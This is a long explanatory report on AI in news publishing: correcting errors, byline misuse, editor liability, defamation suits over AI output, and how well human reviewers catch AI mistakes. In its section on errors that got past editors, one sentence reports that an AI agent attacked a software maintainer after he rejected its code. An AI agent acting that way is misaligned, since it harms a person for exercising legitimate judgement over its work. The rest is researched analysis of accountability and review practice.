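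Correcting errors takes much less time than checking every story. Suppose a site publishes 600 stories a month and six of them contain a serious error. Checking every story for 20 minutes would take 200 hours, while correcting the six at half an hour each would take three hours. But the site can correct only the errors that somebody finds. If readers report only one of the six, the other five stay online.

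Making operators pay for errors should also lead them to check more carefully. Suppose a phone call that costs £40 of an editor's time would remove a 5 per cent chance of publishing a false accusation that does £20,000 of damage. The expected damage is £1,000, so an operator who has to pay for it will make the call. But if only one victim in 50 is ever compensated, the operator's expected cost falls to £20 and it is cheaper to skip the call. The argument depends on victims being able to find the operator and make a claim.

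Someone who answers for an error can also change how the work is done. In 2024, a new reporter at the Cody Enterprise, a Wyoming newspaper, used AI that put invented quotations into his stories. According to Fortune (2024), the editor, Chris Bacon, wrote that he had failed to catch them and that "it was my job". He and the publisher promised to take steps to prevent it from happening again.

### How newsrooms correct their mistakes

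News organisations differ over which errors they must publicly acknowledge. The New York Times's integrity guidelines call for a correction of every factual error, even a misspelled name. The BBC instructs staff in its editorial guidelines to acknowledge serious factual errors. The Editors' Code, which the regulator IPSO enforces for most large British newspapers, requires a correction when an inaccuracy or misleading statement is "significant". The New York Times's rule creates more work, but editors don't have to argue about whether an error is significant, and a run of small corrections can reveal a fault in the process.

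The reporter shouldn't decide alone whether to correct an error, because she has a reason to see her mistake as a matter of interpretation. At The New York Times, complaints go to a supervising editor. If the facts remain in doubt, the paper can say that a statement was imprecise or incomplete without conceding it was false. Someone who can't reach agreement with a British newspaper can take the complaint to IPSO, which can order a correction and decide where it appears.

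The BBC advises stating the error as well as correcting it. If the swimming pool story gave a false closing date, the notice might read: "An earlier version of this article said the pool would close on 1 June. The council has not set a date." A line saying only that the article has changed doesn't help a reader who remembers 1 June. AP requires the word "correction" for a factual error and bans softer words such as "clarifies". A correction to a false accusation is harder to word, because the notice can spread the accusation further, and BBC staff must consult lawyers about correcting anything that may be defamatory.

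The Editors' Code requires corrections to appear "promptly and with due prominence", with an apology where appropriate, but sets no specific deadline. A few lines on page 36 are unlikely to be enough to correct a false front-page headline, though a correction doesn't always have to match the original's page and size. On a website, a notice at the top of the article reaches only people who open it again, so IPSO sometimes requires a link on the homepage as well.

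Editors revise online stories all day, and few readers want a notice about an added quotation or comma. A change needs a notice if someone who read the earlier version would otherwise go on believing something false. Reuters can "refile" a story to fix a typing error, but if a fact was wrong, it reissues the story marked "corrected", with a line explaining the change.

Silent edits are tempting when AI writes an article, because nobody's pride or byline is obviously at stake. Columbia Journalism Review describes an AI-written article at McClatchy, an American newspaper chain, with an error that reporters missed in review. Someone removed the line, but the paper published no correction, apparently against company policy. Greg Farmer, a McClatchy executive, said that journalists had confirmed the article was factual before publication and that the change came shortly afterwards, but neither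 point would help a reader who saw the first version.

A whole article can disappear in the same way. In 2023 the news site Futurism asked Sports Illustrated about authors on its website whose portraits were AI-generated. PBS reports that the authors vanished from the site, at first without explanation. The magazine later said an outside company had supplied the articles and assured it that people wrote them.

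Editors retract a story when they can no longer support its central claim, as Rolling Stone did with its account of a gang rape. It is better to keep the story's web address working and post the retraction there, since people will still follow old links. The BBC treats its online archive as permanent and removes material only in exceptional circumstances.

A news agency's mistakes also appear on other companies' websites. AP sends its customers a corrected version with an editor's note. If the error dates from an earlier news cycle, AP sends a separate item, called a corrective, and asks every newspaper or broadcaster that used the false information to run it. Agencies send a "kill" notice for material that nobody should use. In March 2024, AP, Reuters and others killed a photograph of the Princess of Wales and her children because it showed signs of editing. Many news sites had already published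 it, and an agency can't remove a picture from a customer's website.

### What a byline promises

Kaitlin Durbin, who covers local government for Cleveland.com, returned from her honeymoon in September 2026 to find her name on an article that the site's Express Desk had produced with AI. The article reported that a county's law director was stepping down. *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper* (Dupré, 2026) quotes Durbin as saying that she "did not write or review a word of it". She asked on X whether the company thought it owned her name.

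Cleveland.com removed the name and added a correction: "A reporter's byline was added to the story in error." Its editor, Chris Quinn, called the error "a simple mistake" caused by a miscommunication between two editors, and said staff fixed it as soon as they saw Durbin's post. Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026), which quotes his reply, argues that readers who trusted Durbin's work now have to wonder whether she wrote it.

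The correction was quick and used the right word. But it omitted that the story had carried Durbin's name, so readers who had blamed or credited her learned nothing about her from it. It also didn't identify who had reviewed the article. According to the Express Desk's standard note, staff review and edit its work, but evidently none of them asked the supposed author about the story.

A byline shows readers who gathered the facts and whom to ask about them. It also gives that person a strong reason to check them, as it did for Juan Moreno at Der Spiegel. Durbin faced the same risk to her reputation but had no chance to read the story. Elish's term for this kind of position is "moral crumple zone".

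AI can still draft a story under an honest byline. The AI desk helped Hannah Drown, another Cleveland.com reporter, turn her notes on the possible repossession of 41 sheriff's cruisers into a 600-word article. In a report collected by the AI Incident Database, she says that she still outlines the story and decides what the news is. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the site's rule is to put only the reporter's name on AI-assisted stories unless the reporter did very little, such as forwarding a press release. A reader can't tell from the name alone who chose the words, but can reasonably assume that the reporter supplied the facts, although that assumption was false in Durbin's case.

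Other publishers have had similar disputes. Deck (2026) reports in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?* that at least three journalists at centraljersey.com found stories on their author pages that they hadn't written. Union members at two Ohio newspapers owned by USA Today Co. demanded that their names be removed from stories featuring a company AI tool, according to The NewsGuild's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines over journalistic integrity concerns* (2026).

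Gizmodo reports that two McClatchy newspapers credited AI-written summaries differently. The non-union Centre Daily Times used "Reporting by" and a journalist's name, while the unionised Sacramento Bee named only an editor. If the name in a byline depends on a union contract, the byline does not reliably show who did the work.

### The responsible editor in Sweden

Bylines also don't reliably show who is legally responsible for a story, since a reporter, an editor and a company may all be liable. Sweden avoids this by giving each newspaper a single responsible editor. The owner appoints the editor, who must be an adult living in Sweden, and registers the name with the authorities. News websites not affiliated with a newspaper or broadcaster can join the system by applying for a publication certificate, which also requires a responsible editor.

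Under Swedish constitutional law, the editor answers for everything in the publication, including letters and advertisements. The law treats the editor as having known about and agreed to all of it, so the editor can't avoid liability by saying that a colleague published an article overnight. In return, the editor has the final say over the contents, and any agreement that limits this power is void. Claimants and prosecutors generally can't pursue the reporter or the source instead. If a newspaper has no qualified editor, responsibility passes to the owner, and then to the printer.

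An editor accused of defamation can still win by showing that publishing the information was justifiable in the circumstances, and that it was true or the editor had reasonable grounds for believing it. Verification helps with the second requirement, so an editor who can produce the documents, the second source and the reply from the person the story accused has a much better chance.

This rule would suit an autonomous publishing agent well. It doesn't require the editor to read each story, but an editor who chooses not to read them is no less responsible for them. If Redazione Zero were Swedish and its publisher were the responsible editor, he could let the agents publish overnight, but he would answer for whatever they produced. To defend a false accusation, he would have to persuade a court that approval by another AI model counted as reasonable grounds.

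Naming an editor doesn't guarantee good conduct, and it brings legal protection as well as duties. In 2014 the Swedish site Lexbase used a publication certificate to run a searchable database of people who had appeared in criminal cases, despite a public outcry.

By contrast, Delaware officials unveiled a plan in July to give corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A claimant could then sue the company, but it might have few assets and no person whose reputation was at stake.

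### Who answers for what an AI system writes

In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A private person usually has to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Both tests depend on what people knew or did, so they are hard to apply when software wrote the statement and nobody read it.

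Mark Walters, a radio host, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist that a lawsuit accused him of embezzling money from a gun rights group. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, explains why. The journalist knew that ChatGPT made things up, had seen repeated warnings and didn't believe the claim. Walters proved neither negligence nor actual malice, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage. Loeb & Loeb (2025) explain that he also couldn't claim punitive damages, because Georgia law required him to ask for a correction or retraction first and he never did.

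On negligence, the court noted that Walters had no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done. Such evidence may be easier to provide in a case against a news site, because newsrooms have written down what careful publishers do. A claimant could show a court AP's rules on unnamed sources or the Editors' Code. A warning that AI can make mistakes is also likely to count for less on a news article than in a chat window, since people read news to find out what happened.

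*Starbuck v. Google LLC* shows how a complaint can change a case. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI systems invented about him between August and October 2025, including accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) refused to dismiss the case, so it can now proceed to discovery, where each side must hand over evidence.

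Both sides accept for now that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must eventually prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. He has to "bring home" the knowledge to the people responsible for the publication, and showing that Google as a company was careless or hostile isn't enough. With an autonomous system, there may be nobody who knew about a statement when it first appeared.

A complaint can supply that knowledge. Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first of the 22 statements. Adams found it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have acted but didn't. She also noted that courts have treated a refusal to retract as a possible sign of malice. The allegations remain unproved, and Adams hadn't seen the letters. Google assumed only for this motion that AI output can be defamatory,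 so the decision doesn't settle that point.

Complaints also matter in *Keene v. Google*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) reports that Jimmy Keene, an author and former FBI informant, says Google's AI Overviews (the summaries above its search results) described him as serving life in prison. The first false summary appeared on 24 May 2025. He complained on 27 and 31 May, and Google allegedly apologised both times. False summaries still kept appearing until late June.

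In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let the claim go forward on three of the four statements. Google argued that users could have followed the link to Wikipedia, which didn't contain the false claims. The judge replied that many ordinary users wouldn't do so without a reason for doubt. If Keene counts as a public figure, he will have to prove actual malice. Otherwise he will probably have to prove negligence. The judge's reasoning suggests that news sites can't rely on a list of sources to excuse a false summary of them.

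Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, may have the strongest American claim. It says Google's AI Overviews falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and that one customer cancelled a $150,000 contract as a result. It estimates its total losses at $110 million to $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) notes that the company, unlike Walters, appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a state court because Google missed a deadline, and the question of fault was still open. Wolf River may only need to prove negligence, though Minnesota's courts have sometimes required companies suing the media to prove actual malice on matters of public interest.

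A regional court in Munich went further on 28 May 2026, when it issued a preliminary injunction banning Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies, according to PPC Land. AI Overviews had linked the companies to scams, apparently by confusing them with other firms. Techdirt reports that the court held that the summaries were Google's own content, unlike a list of search results, and that Google hadn't responded properly to the publishers' cease-and-desist letter. German law doesn't require proof of fault for this kind of injunction, although it generally does for damages. Google told reporters that the decision wasn't final, and Security Management reports that it plans to appeal.

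In every one of these cases, the defendant both built and ran the AI system. The rulings don't establish how a court would divide the blame between a news site and another company whose model it uses. The site would be easier to hold responsible, because it chose to publish the story under its own name.

### Duties for an agent's operator

An operator can turn newsroom correction practice into a fairly short set of duties:

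- It publishes a contact address on every story, and a person reads what arrives there. The operator tests the address regularly, since a full inbox looks the same from outside as one that nobody has written to.
- It sets a time limit for each kind of complaint. For example, it might deal with a wrong date within a day, but within two hours decide whether to take down an accusation against a named person while it investigates.
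- It keeps a public log of corrections and retractions, with the old wording, the new wording, the cause and the times of the complaint and the fix. Withdrawals for any other reason go in the log too.
- It sends the correction everywhere the story went, including news feeds, newsletters, social media accounts and translations.
- It searches its other stories for the same error.
- It uses its stop switch on the affected type of story when errors cluster.

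Suppose the council's press office emails at 10:05 to say that the pool's closing date is wrong. The agent took the date from a draft council paper. The editor confirms the error by 10:30, corrects the article and adds a notice. The software then sends the correction to a Polish translation, a news feed and a post on X, and puts it in the next morning's newsletter. This requires a list of every copy, which the operator can build only if the agent records each copy when publishing it.

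If the agent translates the corrected article again, the date will be right but the new version may lose the correction notice. An operator should treat the notice as part of the text, and ask someone who reads Polish to check the translation when the error concerns a person's reputation. The operator can also send a corrective to websites that have copied the story, as AP does, but can't force them to use it.

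The editor should search for similar errors by starting from the cause. Searching for "1 June" would miss an article that took a wrong cost from the same draft paper, but searching the agent's source records would find it. If the model had instead misread a correct document, the editor would look for other stories that used the same type of document.

An operator can work out roughly when errors have clustered. Suppose a site normally issues one correction a month, about the rate at RuntimeWire. If errors come to light independently, the chance of two or more in a day is about 1 in 1,800, so this would happen by luck roughly once in five years. Two corrections in a day are therefore a good reason to pause and look for a common cause. The formula, for an average of *m* corrections a day, is:

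> chance of two or more in a day = 1 − e^(−m) × (1 + m)

With one correction a month, *m* is 1/30. A busier site that averages one correction a day would see two or more on about 26 per cent of days, so it would need a higher trigger. An operator that sets the trigger also has a perverse incentive to record fewer corrections, so the software should count complaints and errors that editors find themselves, as well as published notices.

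The agent can do most of the searching and sending, but a person should settle disputed complaints, preferably someone other than whoever approved the story. If the agent withdraws a story whenever someone objects, a councillor with something to hide can get accurate reporting removed by sending a confident email. If it rejects every complaint that contradicts its sources, it will leave its sources' errors uncorrected. A one-person operator could agree with another small publisher to review each other's disputed complaints.

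These duties also improve the operator's legal position. A quick correction gives a claimant less evidence that anyone knowingly left a falsehood online, and fewer people see the falsehood. But the public log can also help the claimant. If it shows that the agent has confused people with similar names four times, the operator will struggle to explain a fifth. Some operators will keep no log for this reason, which is a reason for press councils or news associations to make one a condition of membership. A separate problem is that readers who saw the original error may never see the correction.

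### Would liability silence small publishers?

Critics object that a one-person news site, unlike Google, can't afford years of litigation. A site can go bankrupt defending a true story, so its owner may delete the story as soon as a lawyer's letter arrives. In a footnote in the Starbuck case, Adams quotes a federal appeals court on the "breathing room" that reporters, commentators and bloggers need, and on the duty to dispose of weak suits quickly. But she found no Delaware precedent for a stricter test at the start of defamation cases, and asked only whether Starbuck's claim was possible. Under the same test, a small publisher could pay heavily for discovery before a court weighed the evidence.

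The standard of care may also favour large companies. OpenAI's expert in the Walters case described the company's efforts to reduce errors as industry-leading, and nobody contradicted him. According to Eric Goldman's blog, a company of OpenAI's size in effect sets the standard for its industry, and smaller companies may not have the resources to meet it.

Supporters reply that anyone can afford the most useful duties, such as providing a working email address and an honest notice, and the law can reward publishers who meet them. Georgia's rule on punitive damages encourages people to ask for a correction before they sue. In England a publisher can make a formal "offer of amends", which combines a correction, an apology and compensation. If the claimant accepts, the court normally sets lower damages than it would after a trial. If the claimant refuses, the offer is usually a complete defence,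 unless the publisher knew or had reason to believe the statement was false and defamatory.

They also argue that an operator with one employee and 600 stories a month can do as much damage as a newspaper with 30 reporters, and that a false accusation of bribery harms the person just as much when the site is a hobby. An operator that can't take the risk of accusing people can leave out crime and court stories, as Redazione Zero does. Some true stories will then go unpublished, but a site that can't check an accusation wasn't well placed to publish it.

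That reply is persuasive for false stories but doesn't deal with threats against true ones. A wealthy developer can threaten to sue over an accurate report about the pool, and a correction policy or an offer of amends won't help a site that has nothing to correct. Most American states have laws that let courts dismiss weak suits over public debate early, and these laws often make the claimant pay the defendant's legal costs. Such laws would protect a small operator better than a lower standard of accuracy would, because a lower standard would mainly protect it when it was wrong.

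## Whether human reviewers catch the errors AI makes

An operator who has to answer for every story has a good reason to make someone read each one before publication. This protects readers only if the reviewer finds the errors, and people who want a human check on every item usually assume the reviewer will. The evidence on how many errors AI makes is fairly good, but there is much less on what share of them a reviewer finds.

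### How often there is something to find

The best-known figures come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions about the news. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing and context, and for whether they mixed opinion with fact or included the assistant's own opinions.

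The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, and Gemini accounted for many of them. The 20 per cent with significant errors of accuracy would probably worry an editor more, since a missing link is easier to fix than a false statement. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12 per cent had significant errors in those quotations. In an answer about a strike by Birmingham's refuse collectors, Perplexity invented one quotation from a union and another from the city council, and reworded a third.

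The error rate depended on the question. Significant problems other than sourcing appeared in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, compared with 47 per cent of answers about how many people died in an earthquake in Myanmar. News stories tend to resemble the earthquake question because the facts keep changing and older reports stay online.

An agent's drafts may contain fewer errors than these answers did. The broadcasters tested free chatbots in May and June 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with a significant problem had already fallen from 51 to 37 per cent in about six months. The EBU (2025) wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there doesn't seem to have been a full repeat. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*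 (2026) still quoted the 45 per cent figure in July 2026.

Chatbots have done better in smaller tests since then. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked them about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines*, reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test that put 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods on the more sensitive topics. But some presented old information as current, or gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, also reports that chatbots can get the facts right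 and still fail on context and judgement. An editor will find such errors harder to spot than a wrong date, because each sentence may be true somewhere or may have been true last year.

Fjell-Ljom, a small newspaper in the Norwegian town of Røros, has used AI on several hundred stories since January 2026, for jobs such as summarising documents and drafting articles. In *Redaksjonen må eie arbeidsflyten, ikke bare testen*, its editor, Vold (2026), lists errors including invented quotations, muddled dates and sums, missing context, and conclusions firmer than the sources allowed. When the paper asked a model to summarise meeting minutes that contained no quotations, the summary several times included some. The content of the quotations wasn't exactly wrong, but nobody had said the words. Having the model check the quotations in its own answer reduced the problem.

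Reviewers therefore still have many problems to find, and the EBU and BBC study shows that journalists can find many of them under good conditions. They had about 120 answers per broadcaster, a list of things to look for, and no publication deadline. Even so, the 45 per cent figure includes only the problems they noticed.

### Three Norwegian news organisations

*I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how long checking takes. Trattner asked the media group Schibsted, the regional daily Bergens Tidende and Fjell-Ljom, but none had measured it, so the times below are estimates by people who run the systems. Trattner discloses that he isn't neutral. Schibsted and Bergens Tidende, which Schibsted owns, help fund his research centre at the University of Bergen, and he is preparing a grant application with Fjell-Ljom.

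At Schibsted's largest newspaper, VG, an AI model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each of about 200 new articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions before any journalist sees them. Across all the newsrooms that use the system, it rejected about one attempt in six in October 2026. A journalist then checks the suggestions, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

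One in six is the share of suggestions the second model rejected, not the first model's error rate. It includes good suggestions that the second model wrongly rejected and leaves out bad ones that it passed, some perhaps because the two models share blind spots. The suggestions were also for headlines and search terms, which are much easier to check than the facts in an article.

Bergens Tidende doesn't currently let AI write its articles, but a model writes a short version of each one after the reporter has finished. The reporter and then an editor check the short version. The newspaper's development editor estimates that checking takes the reporter between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes.

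He guesses that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because the grammar is clumsy or it misses what the reporter considers the main point. He told Trattner that invented facts "almost never" appear. As far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake this way.

The number of fixes depends on the reviewers as well as the model, because nobody fixes an error that nobody notices. If *d* is the reviewers' detection rate, and they wrongly "fix" nothing that was sound, then:

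> share published with an error = share fixed × (1 − d) ÷ d

Suppose a newsroom publishes 20 stories a day and its reviewers fix 10 per cent of the short versions. If they catch 90 per cent of the faulty ones, about 1 per cent are published with an error, or one every four or five days. If they catch only half, 10 per cent are, or two a day. The newsroom would record the same number of fixes in both cases. The absence of any known critical mistake is some evidence against the lower catch rate, though readers are less likely to report a summary that misses the point than one that accuses the wrong man.

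Trattner mainly concludes that checking AI output takes little time for whoever did the original work. He contrasts reporters at Bergens Tidende with office workers in two surveys. In one, by the software company Workday, employees lost nearly 40 per cent of the time AI had saved them to redoing its work. In the other, each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't took nearly two hours to deal with. Trattner acknowledges that these surveys cover longer documents and rely on self-reports. But the reporter already knows the right answer, whereas the office worker often has to find it before she can judge the AI's version.

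That explanation may also account for why the development editor said "almost never" while Johanna Johansson, who works on AI at Schibsted, told Trattner that hallucinations are "surprisingly common". The editor was talking about summaries of finished articles, and Johansson about AI-generated content in general. Trattner can't tell how much of the difference comes from the easier task and how much from the better-informed checker.

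An autonomous publishing agent has no reporter who can check its work from memory. If a summary of the swimming pool story dates the sale notice to March, the reporter who wrote the story will remember that it was April. An editor who receives the same sentence from an agent has to find the notice first. Bergens Tidende's estimates are therefore good evidence for letting AI summarise what a journalist has already reported, but they can't show how well an editor would check stories that no journalist reported.

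### Errors that got past editors

In February 2026 the American technology site Ars Technica retracted an article because it contained invented quotations. *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet* (Geerling, 2026) reports that an AI tool the writer used had made up the quotations and attributed them to Scott Shambaugh, the software maintainer whom an AI agent had attacked after he rejected its code. Asking Shambaugh whether he had said the words would have exposed the error.

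*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) is the trade publication Press Gazette's running list of AI errors that newsrooms published. The New York Times published an AI-generated summary of the views of Pierre Poilievre, Canada's opposition leader, as a quotation from him. The editor of the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming had missed the same kind of error two years earlier.

Made-up quotations seem particularly hard to catch by reading a draft. They usually match what the person thinks, as they did in Fjell-Ljom's summaries, so an editor who knows the subject has no reason to doubt them. The quotation marks also imply that somebody heard or copied the words. An editor who has only the draft therefore has almost no chance of catching the error. Yet few errors are easier to catch with the source open, and a simple program can search a transcript for the exact words.

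Other cases on Tobitt's list involve the author's identity. The Mississippi Free Press ran an AI-written column under the name of someone who didn't exist, and its staff suspected nothing until an invoice arrived under a different name. Wired had caught a supposed freelance called Margaux Blanchard in the same way the year before. In both cases an editor had already accepted the text, and the payment details revealed the false identity.

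In some entries, editors failed to detect the use of AI, which is different from failing to detect an error. The Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because the writer had used ChatGPT in editing them, against the site's policy, and the Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it.

Nobody can calculate a detection rate from a list like Tobitt's, because it records failures that became public and most of the errors editors catch leave no public trace. Tobitt does note that commissioning editors sometimes expose fake journalists before publication. Other failures have probably gone unnoticed or unreported. Håvard Wannebo, one of two AI mentors who visited about 60 Norwegian newsrooms, told Silvola (2026), in *KI-mentorene har rundet 60 redaksjoner*, that he had seen some serious cases on his travels. He worries that a local paper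 could lose its readers' trust through a single bad AI mistake.

### Nine minutes a story

Even a careful reviewer needs time to catch errors. Waugh (2026) reports in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter* that the business news site Quartz published at least 52 articles under Cris Tolomia's name on 8 October 2026, on topics from dog breeds to cybersecurity. Tolomia appears to use AI heavily and writes nearly all of the site's daily news. Waugh describes the site's output as mostly rewrites of other publishers' material.

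If Tolomia worked for eight hours without a break and had no help, each article got:

> 480 minutes ÷ 52 articles ≈ 9 minutes

Those nine minutes have to cover choosing the story and producing, checking and publishing the text. Waugh puts the total output at about 20,000 words a day, or roughly 385 per article. Reading 385 words takes about a minute and a half, and reading an original article twice as long would take another three minutes, which leaves less than five minutes for everything else.

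At this rate, a reviewer working all day could just manage to compare every rewrite with its source, and she might catch a changed figure or an invented quotation. But she wouldn't have time to ring anyone, wait for a reply or look for a second source, so any error in the original article would pass into the rewrite. With 52 articles on unrelated subjects, she also couldn't know each subject well enough to notice when something looked odd.

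Quartz is an extreme case, but editors have less time per story wherever AI speeds up writing and the number of editors stays the same. Because of fatigue, the Indian news site Scroll limits its AI output to what staff can monitor. Its head of AI told the Reuters Institute that staff have to go through AI material with a "fine-tooth comb", including copy they would otherwise have been comfortable publishing. At the Finnish broadcaster Yle, a former head of responsible AI worried that the work was falling on already overloaded middle managers.

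### Automation bias

More time helps only if reviewers use it to look for errors, and automation bias makes that less likely. Even a diligent editor can develop this bias. Suppose she checks 200 AI drafts against their sources and finds that 196 are sound. She has learned, correctly, that checking usually turns up no errors, so on a busy day she skips a few checks. She then finds fewer errors, which makes the drafts look more reliable, so she skips more.

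*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that agents make this problem worse. An agent repeatedly asks its user for approval, and the user gradually stops reading what she is approving. She also sees the agent's answer before forming her own view, which makes her more likely to agree with it. The paper cites studies that found people treat fluent prose, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. AI-written news is usually fluent and often includes citations as well.

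Their paper also draws on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the person supervising it gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, so she is less prepared when it fails. An editor who hasn't phoned a council in two years may no longer know whom to ring about a doubtful closing date, and a young journalist who has only approved AI drafts may never have learned.

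Mitchell and colleagues conclude in a position paper that current ways of building and using agents actively damage human oversight. Much of their evidence on agents comes from programmers. Experienced developers, for example, tend to assume that code is correct once it passes its automated tests. A news editor could easily treat a fact-checking agent's approval the same way, but we can't infer from programmers' habits how often editors do this.

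A working paper by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school, which the Reuters Institute describes, offers more direct evidence that people accept wrong answers. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and still became more confident. But the participants weren't editors protecting their own publication's reputation, and an editor who answers to a lawyer may well be more suspicious.

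As AI makes fewer errors, human reviewers may miss a larger share of them. In laboratory studies of visual search, the kind of task airport baggage screeners do, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. If the same applies to editing, halving the errors a model makes would cut the number published by less than half.

Mitchell and colleagues want developers to add deliberate friction, and employers to rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and keep their skills in use. In a newsroom, the software could block approval until the editor had opened the main source. It could also hide the fact-checking agent's verdict until she had recorded her own. Both would slow her down, which an operator who adopted AI to save time may not like.

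### When the reviewer takes the blame

Some critics think a reviewer in name only is worse than none, because she takes blame that would otherwise fall on the system and the company behind it. Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone."

For *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. One journalist described a woman who had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The journalist felt sorry for her because she had been busy and stressed, but still thought it was her responsibility, saying "we own our stories". Another said that their pay and resources limited how much they could verify, but that they could show a source for every sentence. A manager at a public broadcaster thought that because the organisation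 couldn't hire 15,000 people to double-check AI texts, it should take responsibility unless an employee had been negligent or had skipped the approval procedure.

That exception matters because staff under pressure will sometimes skip procedures, and the organisation can then cite a rule they had no time to follow.

The researcher Ben Green made a broader criticism in 2022, after studying 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make faulty systems look acceptable and shift responsibility away from those who chose them. Green wanted an agency to show that human oversight works before relying on it. If the same standard applied to news, an operator who defended an unreliable agent by saying that an editor approves its stories would need evidence that the editor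 catches the errors.

Defenders of human review can reply that blame is useful because an editor whose name is on a story has a reason to check it. Sweden's responsible editor is responsible even for articles they never read, but also has the final say over everything in the publication. A reviewer who must approve 50 stories before six o'clock and can't hold any back takes the blame without that authority. The criticism applies most strongly to that arrangement, and an operator can largely avoid it by letting the reviewer reject stories, slow the agent down or ask for help.

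### What the AI leaves out

Even reviewers with enough time and authority have difficulty catching what an AI tool leaves out. Yu and colleagues found that journalists check what AI tools return but have no comparable way of checking for omissions. One journalist couldn't get an AI tool to find Arabic sources on a foundation in the Middle East. When the same journalist researched a topic they had covered before, the tool returned only their own earlier articles. They noticed because they knew the articles, but someone new to the subject might have thought the search had gone well.

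Nine of the 16 interviewees described this or a similar limit. Most treated it as a matter of professional skill and responded by rewriting the instructions, checking original documents or doing the job themselves. Those responses are sensible, but they depend on someone noticing the omission.

In one of their own tests, the researchers asked three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a publicly available German investigation. Two systems failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the investigation's web address, all three answered correctly. An editor who already knew about the investigation could have corrected the answer in a minute, but she would have had little need to ask an AI system in the first place.

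In another test, AI models rewrote 12 articles for five kinds of reader. The researchers had listed two to four pieces of information that readers needed to understand each article. The new versions kept the main idea but only about 75 per cent of those pieces. Telling the models to preserve the meaning raised this by about five percentage points. If an editor approves only the original article and AI then adapts it, some readers get a version the editor hasn't approved.

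Yu and colleagues aimed to show how omissions happen rather than how often, and they didn't compare AI research with an ordinary web search, which also misses things. A human reporter can overlook a source too, but a desk editor can ask her whom she called and whom she didn't, and she may remember deciding not to call someone.

The reporter's advantage at Bergens Tidende is also greatest in catching omissions. A common fault there is a summary that misses the main point, and the reporter sees it at once because she knows what the summary should contain. An editor reading an agent's story about the swimming pool wouldn't know that Marsh had met two other developers. To help her, the agent's record could list the searches it ran and the pages it found but didn't use. Developers don't always supply such records. Of 24 AI systems for scientific research that Ding and colleagues examined, 83 per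 cent came with their code, but only 38 per cent came with the details needed to reproduce a run.

### A test with planted errors

A newsroom could test its editors with planted errors, just as an operator can test automated checkers. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of fake weapons to the X-ray pictures. Fjell-Ljom plans to build fixed sets of journalistic tasks that it can rerun whenever a model or workflow changes. These tasks would test the AI, but some of the material could also test the editors.

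The newsroom would start with real AI drafts that someone had already checked thoroughly, and add the kinds of errors that models make. These would include an invented quotation, an outdated figure, a claim that its source doesn't support and an omission that changes the meaning. As with automated checkers, some of the errors should be in the source documents. The editors would know that tests happen but not when, and the software would have to keep every planted error from being published, whatever the editor decided.

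Each editor would work at different speeds on different days. At 20 stories in an eight-hour day, she has 24 minutes per story. At 50, she has just under ten, which is close to the pace at Quartz. The newsroom would record how many planted errors she finds, how many sound stories she wrongly holds back, and how long she takes. It should keep the errors fairly rare, because an editor who expects an error in every second story will read differently from an editor who expects one a week.

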